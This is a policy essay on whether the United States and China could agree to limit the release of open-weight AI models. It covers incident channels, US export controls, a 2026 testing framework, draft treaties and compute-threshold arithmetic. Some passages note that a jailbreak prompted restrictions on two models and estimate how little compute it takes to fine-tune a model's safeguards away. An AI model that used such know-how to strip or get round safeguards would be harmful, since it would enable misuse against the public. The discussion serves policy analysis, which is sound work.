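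The military understanding shows that the administration can accept mutual restraint in principle, but it is weak evidence that the administration would accept more burdensome restraint, such as a limit on open weights. The United States gives up very little under the understanding if its commanders never meant to let a machine start a war. A limit on open weights would restrict private companies that do want to publish, and officials would have to check every large release.

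The administration also accepts binding rules when it writes them itself. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. These rules carry penalties and apply far beyond American territory. (China is drafting its own export controls on AI.) The United States can drop its chip rules without asking anyone, whereas a treaty would take away some of that freedom. That freedom distinguishes the rules it imposes from those it refuses more than the number of countries involved does.

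### Could warnings lead to limits?

An incident channel could plausibly lead to a limit on releases. The two governments need a shared scale of danger to decide when to send an alert. A scale that separates a nuisance from a serious incident could also help negotiators set a capability threshold for models. Negotiators would then learn from incident reports which abilities cause trouble in practice. Yuyuan Tantian makes a version of this argument, that without reports there are no cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

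In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has shown interest in a related idea, testing systems before release. If American and Chinese testers trusted the same tests, negotiators would have solved one of the hardest technical problems in a treaty on open weights. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with something easier: limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. He warns that distrust could hold back even these exchanges.

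Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a different order to the Security Council. He would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways for governments to verify each other's promises, and then add a global alert system. Washington has started with the alerts, which are the easiest part to agree on because no one has to give anything up. Agreement on alerts is therefore weak evidence that countries will agree on the rest.

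The Cold War example is less encouraging than it first appears, because the hotline agreement did not produce the treaty banning most nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that treaty less than two months after the hotline agreement, but diplomats had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides into wanting more than a direct link between their capitals.

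An alert channel is also badly suited to open-weight models. Bessent wants each government to report serious incidents involving its own country's models. That can work for a closed model, because the developer sees how people use it and can cut them off. But if a criminal in a third country downloads a model made by China's Moonshot AI and uses it to attack an American port, the company and the Chinese government may never know. The Americans would probably find out first. Even a prompt warning from Beijing could not bring the weights back. It would mainly help other possible victims prepare.

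For now, the channel seems more likely to substitute for a limit than to lead to one. The administration can point to it in answer to calls for guardrails. Bessent, the official most open to cooperation, said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He did not suggest asking China to stop publishing such models.

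The channel would be more useful if the two governments used it before a release. Each could promise to tell the other when a company in its country was about to publish the weights of a model above an agreed threshold, and to leave time for testing, as Moonshot briefly did with Kimi K3. A duty to give notice would not stop anyone from publishing, so it should be easier for Trump to accept than a ban. The two countries would still have to agree on the threshold.

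## How the United States treats open weights at home

No federal rule currently requires a developer to notify the government or ask its permission before publishing a model's weights, and since July 2025 federal policy has encouraged publication. A treaty on weight release would therefore create an obligation that the United States has not yet placed on its own companies. For example, if the United States promised to warn China before a powerful open-weight model came out, it would first have to get that warning from an American company. The government has restrained closed models, however, including two that it forced off the market in June 2026.

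### Why Washington promotes open models

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives practical and strategic reasons for encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. Start-ups can build on an open model without depending on a closed provider, organisations with sensitive data can run one themselves, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The strategic reason is that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and the White House wanted leading ones "founded on American values" (quoted in FedScoop).

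The White House also wrote in its plan that the choice between open and closed release is fundamentally up to the developer. A treaty limiting weight release would contradict that position more directly than it would contradict anything Vance or Kratsios said abroad. But the plan is a statement of policy, which a president can change without Congress. Its practical steps were also modest, mainly improving access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models.

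Official support for open models predates Trump's return to office. President Biden's 2023 order on AI barely mentioned them, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, except to group the largest with other models that needed tests before release. The cut-off was 10^26 computing operations in training. A later report from a Commerce Department agency was far more positive about openness. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

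The strategic reason has become more pressing since 2025 because Chinese companies now publish most of the best open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. In June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. This is roughly what the White House feared when it wrote about global standards, since a public body that builds on a Chinese model has less reason to buy an American one later.

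Some American companies have tried to respond with open models of their own. In August 2025, weeks after the Action Plan, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion, its first open-weight models since GPT-2. State of AI rates their reasoning close to that of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Two months later Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, raised $2 billion and called itself America's open frontier lab. Nvidia, whose chips run many open models, released Nemotron 3 in March 2026. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, was by contrast reportedly preparing to keep its next generation of models closed, according to longform.social.

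The government has supported these efforts less than the Action Plan might suggest. In August 2026 the White House listed 15 technologies as critical to national security, and open-weight AI was not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Perhaps officials saw no need for a separate entry.

### Published weights and the export rules

Export controls are the United States' main tool for keeping AI technology from rivals, but they have never covered published weights, even under the administration that expanded them the most.

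In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued what people call the AI diffusion rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the list of controlled technologies for the first time. It worked in three steps:

1. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, smaller closed models and all open-weight models fell outside it.
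2. The department sorted countries into three tiers. Nobody could send covered weights to the third, which included China.
3. Elsewhere outside the United States, only companies with headquarters in the first tier could store covered weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that their data centres also had to meet strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains.

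*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, puts the threshold at roughly double the computing power used to train the most advanced models of the time. The department was therefore regulating the next generation of models more than the existing one. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

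The withdrawal of the diffusion rule changed nothing for open models, because an older and broader exclusion already covered them. American export regulations do not apply to "published" technology, meaning technology that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. An open-weight model counts as published once anyone can freely download it. The diffusion rule explicitly repeated this exclusion for weights.

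Under the diffusion rule, an American company could not have sent the weights of a large closed model to a single customer in China, but it could have published the same weights for everyone, including that customer, without a licence. *The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that exemptions like this one made the rule largely symbolic. That is a little harsh, because the most capable models were closed and the rule would have made it harder to move them to poorly guarded data centres abroad.

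One reason for the exclusion is that licensing decisions depend on who will receive a technology, and a publisher has no particular recipient in mind. Another is that restrictions on publishing raise free speech questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but would build protections for speech into any licensing system.

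Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. This is about right for weights already on the internet, but less clearly so for weights that a company still holds, because the Commerce Department could narrow its exclusion for published material, which is part of its own regulations. The department has already done this for some published encryption software, so an exception for the weights of very capable models would have a precedent, though it would face a court challenge.

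### The June order and two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on cyber threats from advanced AI. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the government uses classified benchmarks to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" under the order, and that agencies had to write a voluntary framework for reviewing them. A developer that takes part lets the government examine a model up to 30 days before release.

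The order was a compromise. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, and that the White House dropped it in May amid weeks of internal conflict. A summary on Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles, still calls the final version a notable departure for an administration that had resisted almost anything that might slow the industry.

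The new framework gave officials no way to stop a release, but ten days later the Commerce Department used the export rules to restrict access to two models. On 12 June it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that kept the models from helping with hacking. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

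The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports the general rules would otherwise allow. Such a letter requires no new regulation or public comment period. According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad types a prompt and gets a reply while the weights stay on the company's servers. If so, American export law can cover text that a closed model writes for a Canadian, but not the complete weights of an open model that the same Canadian downloads.

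Lawfare calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model and not just to the chips that train it. (The diffusion rule would have done so earlier if it had survived.) The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have been preparing the release for some time, so the order cannot have caused it, though Lawfare describes it as the market's reply. The order did make Z.ai's sales pitch much more convincing, because foreign companies that relied on Fable 5 had just lost it overnight over a letter they had never seen.

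The government relented, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days. The order was probably too broad, and it cost Anthropic and its customers a good deal. But it was reversible. Anthropic had switched the models off when the government was worried about them, and it could switch them back on once the department lifted the restriction.

The administration's officials tell other countries that AI must not be slowed down, but in this episode they were willing to take two of the best American models off the market when they feared what foreigners could do with them. They had no objection in principle to restricting access to a dangerous model, at least when the restriction lasted only a few weeks and they set its terms.

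### The August testing framework

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies the framework that Trump's June order had called for. A month later it had still not published the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Almost everything outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous people who attended the briefings or heard about them, but their accounts agree on the main points.

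According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a risk to national security. The last two conditions are not clearly defined. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a highly secure environment with detailed records of who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access.

The testing is voluntary, but *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, cites industry executives who thought it risky to skip, especially if someone later found a safety problem. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework. Ramkumar expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have to work with the government, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

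American open-weight models are exempt from the White House's AI vetting plan, three people told Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Axios adds that the framework has an explicit clause under which nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released.

These are two separate protections. The definition keeps open models out of the tests altogether, while the clause protects them only after release. If officials removed the word "closed" from the definition, they could start testing open models before publication without changing the clause.

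Chinese open models are outside the framework because their developers have not volunteered. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Another person told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting the government's favor, and that China doesn't care about that. No domestic American rule, voluntary or not, could do much about this.

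### Restraining the models that can be withdrawn

The United States has restrained closed models, which a company can withdraw after release, but exempted open ones. This seems backwards, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. Officials can stop it only before then, and the government has chosen not to examine open models at that stage.

Nobody seems to have designed it this way. It happened partly because the most capable American models are closed, and any government worried about hacking would begin with those. It also happened partly because export law works by regulating an exporter. Commerce could write to Anthropic because Anthropic controls every use of Mythos 5, but once a model is on thousands of foreign computers, Commerce has no one to write to. Only the August exemption was plainly a choice, since the programme was voluntary and the White House could have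 invited the developers of open models to take part.

The exemption has made little difference so far. Current American open models trail the frontier by several months and lack state-of-the-art capabilities, so the framework would probably have left them out anyway. The exemption will start to matter if an American company releases an open model near the frontier. It would then also give developers a bad incentive, because they could avoid a month of government testing by releasing a model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do that, since they make their money by selling access to their models. A company that makes its money elsewhere, such as from chips or advertising, might find it easier.

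### The case for the exemption

Supporters defend the exemption mostly on grounds of competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries. This worry is reasonable, since Chinese developers are already far ahead in open models. Nvidia could withstand a 30-day wait, but the exemption also protects smaller developers, who have fewer lawyers and no secure facility for holding a model during that time.

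Brookings also argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That is true for a bank that wants to run one safely, but much less so when a criminal removes the safeguards and misuses the system.

In *Model Panic*, the free-market R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider really controls a capability, or only decides who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Events in June 2026 partly answer that question. Foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could download GLM-5.2 the next day, but in CAISI's hacking tests it only matched an American model four months older. The restriction therefore left foreigners with capable hacking tools and kept only the newest ones from them. That delay has some value if defenders use the time, but otherwise not very much.

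Industry makes a broader case. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) points out that open-source software supports most of the internet and underlies systems used by the American military. The comparison with software holds for the benefits of openness but not for the risks. When the maintainers of an open-source program fix a dangerous bug, most users will want the update, but someone who has downloaded a model to attack a hospital will not install an update that makes it refuse.

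Anthropic, which publishes no frontier weights, worries most about authoritarian governments using powerful AI for military superiority or repression, and it considers the openness of models irrelevant to that danger. It suggests that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. This seems right, and it helps opponents of limits on open release, because such limits would do nothing about a secret model. But a public model that any criminal can use is a separate problem, and it still deserves attention even if the secret one remains unsolved.

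### The case against it

The main argument against the exemption is that the release of a model's weights cannot be undone, and the August framework strengthens this argument. The government believes some models are dangerous enough to examine under guard for a month before anyone may use them. It is hard to see why such a model would need less examination if its developer planned to give it to everyone permanently.

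The capabilities in question already exist. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the model had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in other widely used software, as R Street itself recounts. In July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. Counting from April, an open model should have reached the level of Mythos between August and November, though Kimi K3's poor results on the Chrome browser suggest it may take longer. Either way, the exemption was likely to face a hard test within a year or so of its introduction.

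Some people who want open models to succeed also object that if only closed models can get a government test, businesses may hesitate to use an open model that lacks one, even when it is cheaper. According to Ifeng's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report, some officials share this worry and fear that the double standard could make American companies less willing to develop open models at all. But the same officials accept that a wait of up to 30 days could also hold the technology back.

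Critics of the exemption do not generally want a ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a rigorous assessment of a model's risks decides how freely the developer can release it. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, arguing that otherwise the world will use Chinese ones. This position is probably the closest to the administration's goals, because Hedlin accepts that America should compete in open models and asks only that the ones it publishes be harder to misuse. However, developers do not yet know how to make safeguards survive much fine-tuning, so a company could do all that Hedlin asks and still publish a dangerous model.

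### Signs that open models could face review

Officials began to qualify the exemption almost at once. At the 4 August briefing, they told industry that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, The Daily Signal, 2026). Xinhua reported that exempt models might face review if their capabilities jumped.

A week later, a White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably cover open models within months, once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) noted that this would reverse, or at least soften, what officials had told companies at the start of the month.

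A trigger defined as "state-of-the-art" rises with the frontier, so a model that is always half a year behind would never meet it. Open models will eventually pass a trigger fixed at the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6. If WIRED's source described the plan accurately, the White House has a capability threshold for open weights in mind, although it would lead to a voluntary test rather than a limit. The threshold would also be the same for open and closed models, which is lenient to open ones because safeguards that hold in a closed service will not hold in a model people can download.

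Because the framework is secret, the White House could make this change without announcing it, or it could drop the idea. The source was anonymous, and the official said the framework was voluntary largely because Trump insists that formal regulation would only help China catch up.

In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders create their own organisation to set safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, listed the security of open weights among his priorities for the force. The force will have trouble setting priorities at first, because it has to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls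 "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". An industry standards body dominated by developers of closed models would also have a conflict of interest over open weights, because those developers would be writing rules for their cheapest competitors.

### What controls can reach, and whether the door is closing

Even a government that wanted to restrain open models would have few places to do it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them and running one with trillions of weights takes a fair number too. The rule of 16 November 2026 on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad fits this approach, since it could slow the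 next Chinese model before there are any weights to publish.

Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of computing power. Openness helps make up for the shortage and gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. US chip controls may have weakened Chinese companies while also giving them another reason to publish their models.

The other point at which a restriction could work is before the developer publishes the weights. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. A ban could not be implemented for models that are already out, but it looks feasible for future ones, at least within one country, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and the government knows where they are. But Washington has that kind of access only to American companies,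 and the decision about Chinese models is up to Beijing.

In early July 2026, China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report on the meeting. Nine days after that report, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

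The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Cheung and Wang think China is settling on a tiered system in which companies release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review and keep the most sensitive ones within China. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that because the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights, it evidently did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

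On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers models containing restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not when foreigners use them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already released as open source is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open models.

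It is uncertain whether the Chinese draft would restrict open weights in practice. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the draft came out, and simplified licensing could turn out to be a formality. Still, the draft would give the Chinese government a legal occasion to review an open model before it leaves the country, which the US government lacks. Under American law, a developer exempts weights by publishing them, while the Chinese draft would exempt only what is already public and require a licence for the rest.

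If China did stop its companies from publishing their best models, the strongest argument for the American exemption would be much weaker, because limiting open models at home would no longer leave the market to Chinese developers. The two countries would also be closer to a reciprocal limit than their diplomats have ever brought them, even without negotiating one. The White House might instead see a chance for Nvidia and other American developers to fill the gap in the market, since it set out in 2025 to make American open models the world's standard.

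## What a treaty restricting weight release would oblige the United States to do

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several AI treaties detailed enough to read like legal texts. Most aim to prevent the training of dangerous models and limit the publication of weights only as a side effect, if at all. A treaty that covered only the release of weights would need only some of the duties in these drafts, plus a few they leave out.

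### Two drafts and their terms

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning every AI system trained with more than a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much longer draft, with 15 articles, by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it with current methods.

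| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What members must forbid | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above the threshold | Training above the threshold, and research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train |
| Threshold, in computing operations | 10^24 | 10^24 for new models; 10^23 for further training of models that predate the agreement |
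| Lighter duties below it | From 10^21, developers must show safeguards such as information security and outside audits | From 10^22, developers need approval for each training run and accept monitoring |
| Exemptions | None above the threshold | Possible for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses judged safe |
| Inspecting body | Members promise to negotiate one | A technical body under a council of the United States and China, each with a veto |
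| Penalties | None specified; members report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council | Extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |
| Way out | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the departing state gives up or disables its large chip clusters |

Miotti's ban on "transfer" would cover publishing weights, and his ban on possession would oblige the United States to forbid people to keep some models they had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train and China's DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, which puts both over Miotti's threshold. The United States could not enforce the ban on possession without searching a great many private computers.

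The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't ban publishing weights. They accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and try only to prevent large modifications. Under their draft, a company could train a new model with 5 × 10^23 operations, get the inspectors' approval for the run, and then put the weights on Hugging Face. In a separate list of things governments could do now, they suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for open weights that bear on biological and similar weapons, which is the closest they come to a release rule.

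*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes a milder proposal. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. This system would license development, but it would still need a rule on whether developers may publish a model that passes.

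These drafts are also vague about when the limits should end. Miotti would lift the ban once an agency had "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely, and Scher and colleagues list possible conditions without settling on any. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats this as an open problem. Deciding when to end a limit on release is easier, because the limit on a particular model could end when defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit, or when people can already download an equally capable model.

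### What Washington would have to do

The United States would mainly have to forbid anyone under its jurisdiction to publish weights, which no federal rule does today. The ban would have to cover companies, universities, individuals and government agencies. It would also have to cover indirect routes, such as an American company sending the weights to a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty and publishing them from there. Scher and colleagues address a similar problem in their research ban, where a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They make each government responsible for the part that happens on its territory.

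The United States would also have to make companies protect unpublished weights, because a thief who posts them online does the same damage as a developer who publishes them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. When he wrote, no company had reached level three, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service takes roughly level five. A treaty would have to set a standard of protection, since it could not sensibly promise that no theft would succeed. This would be one of the easier duties to accept, because American companies already have good reasons to want better security.

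Washington would find the duty to report or license training runs the hardest part of the MIRI draft to accept. Before any run above 10^22 operations, the developer would have to disclose its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would then have to approve the run in writing, so the Chinese inspector could veto it. This rule could cover experiments at American universities. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do 10^22 operations in about a week, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

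Belfield's first step would be enough for a release treaty. Companies would tell their own government before a very large training run, so the government would know which models might come up for release in the next year.

The MIRI draft would require a country to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection needs the agreement of both council members, and the draft has no rule that takes away the vote of the country under suspicion, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centres. The council also needs consensus to find that a country has broken the agreement. These rules protect American sovereignty, but they leave the two countries that matter most with few options between their own spying and the "protective actions" that the draft allows, which include air strikes.

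Under a release treaty, access to the model itself before publication would be more useful. A company would normally resist showing its weights to a foreign government, but it has less to lose if it plans to publish them in a few weeks. If the model fails the test and stays unpublished, however, foreign testers with a copy of the weights would have what the treaty was meant to contain. They should therefore test through a service or on the developer's own machines.

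It is not clear which American agency would run these tests. CAISI, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and several others each have part of the expertise or authority, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. China has a similar problem. Before the United States could promise China that a dangerous model would stay unpublished, it would have to decide who had the authority to stop an American company from releasing one.

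The United States would also need a rule for hosting sites. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* suggests requiring cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have passed American safety certification before hosting them. This would give Washington some power over Chinese models, since 41 percent of the models people download from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, even though China blocks the site. The rule would mostly slow casual users, since other copies would stay in circulation.

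### One model, several thresholds

For a standard model, a common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that weight. If a model uses only a fraction of its weights on each token, only the weights in use count.

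Take a model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The table compares this figure with the thresholds in the two drafts and others that Scholefield and colleagues collect. PauseAI is a campaign group. Tolga Bilge's proposal is called the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | What it triggers | The example model |
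|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | Ban | 36 times over |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban on training | 36 times over |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Regulation | 3.6 times over |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for "systemic risk" | 3.6 times over |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban | 1.4 times over |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | 10^26 | Reporting | Under, at 36 percent |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Safety duties | Under, at 36 percent |

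Every international proposal in the table would cover the model, and neither American rule would have. To get under 10^24 operations with the same 15 trillion tokens, the developer would have to shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters. The drafters also count operations differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit ones or take the raw total, whichever is higher. A treaty would need one method, because a developer near the threshold would choose whichever gave the lower count.

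The same formula shows that a compute threshold cannot prevent people from removing a model's safeguards. Someone who downloaded the example model could do so by training it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, a generous estimate. That would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/400 of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. The draft's cap on further training of older models, 10^23 operations, would allow training on about 42 billion tokens. The cap would keep people from turning an old model into a much better one, but not from making it dangerous to the public.

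### How a smaller model catches up

A model trained below the threshold can match one trained above it. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. Because the small model learns from worked solutions instead of raw text, it needs far less compute to reach a given level on the tasks those solutions cover. If a treaty counts only the small model's own training, it leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Scher and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this by restricting runs above 10^22 to techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could leave distillation off it.

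Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems, or get better answers by letting it work longer on each question. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count this extra compute. Open weights make the problem worse because hundreds of other people can each train the model further, adding to the developer's total, without any single run coming near a threshold.

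Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model with 10^24 operations in a little over three years, and with 10^25 in about 14 months. Progress also comes in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

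Miotti would respond to progress by having yearly conferences lower his proposed threshold. Scher and colleagues would try to stop that progress by banning much of the research. Governments would interview researchers, and some organisations would have auditors inside them. This would be a much heavier obligation for the United States than any limit on releasing weights.

A capability test avoids most of this because it measures what a model can do, regardless of how it was developed. Testers would remove the safeguards, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and see whether it could break into a defended network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model that could do these things would fail, even if it had been made by distillation.

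Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, and limit compute instead only because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Belfield gives much the same reason. This is a good reason to use compute when limiting training, but it mostly doesn't apply to limiting release, because by then the model exists and testers can examine it. A treaty on weights could use a low compute threshold to decide which models need a test, and the test results to decide which ones stay unpublished.

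The tests are the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can significantly change the result. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be no help to someone trying to build a weapon. He would start with the evidence that would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether novices do better with the model, and design tests to produce it. Such trials are slow, and negotiators would have to decide what happens to a model while one is running. Miotti, in earlier work with Akash Wasil, wanted developers to prove that a model is safe. An unclear result would then delay publication, whereas it would permit publication if the rule instead required proof of danger.

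### What other countries could check

Foreign testers can download a published model and examine it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026) that this makes open weights a good place for the United States and China to start cooperating. They propose beginning with a technical working group and shared standards, and leaving a treaty for later.

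Such checks work for capabilities but not for compute. Anyone who downloads the example model can count its 400 billion parameters, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the model was trained on. If the developer claimed 400 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the formula would give 9.6 × 10^23 operations, just under the threshold in both drafts. The model would perform suspiciously well for that much compute, but the developer could credit a new algorithm.

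Nobody can recall published weights, so notice before publication is more useful than detection afterwards, but developers currently give little notice. According to the dates in Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights only eleven days after announcing the model, which was too little time for a trial with novices.

Private transfer is much harder to detect than public release. At two bytes per parameter, the example model would fit on a portable drive, at about 800 gigabytes. A developer could give copies to an allied government or a dozen favoured customers, any of whom might leak them. The treaty would have to define how many recipients count as publication. Enforcement would depend mainly on insiders reporting violations, so the MIRI draft's whistleblower protections, which include asylum, would be worth copying.

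Secret training is also hard to detect, especially when it uses few chips. Based on Scher and colleagues' figures for 16 H100s, training the example model would take about six weeks on 10,000 of these chips, or about 14 months on 1,000. They think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. But 1,000 chips could finish a run of 10^24 operations in 12 days. As algorithms improve, more of the training that matters will need few enough chips to be hard to detect.

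A country that trained a model in secret and kept it to itself would not break a treaty on release. Monitoring chips and data centres would still warn other governments that a large model was coming and let them check a developer's claim about compute. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. Belfield describes a lighter method, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

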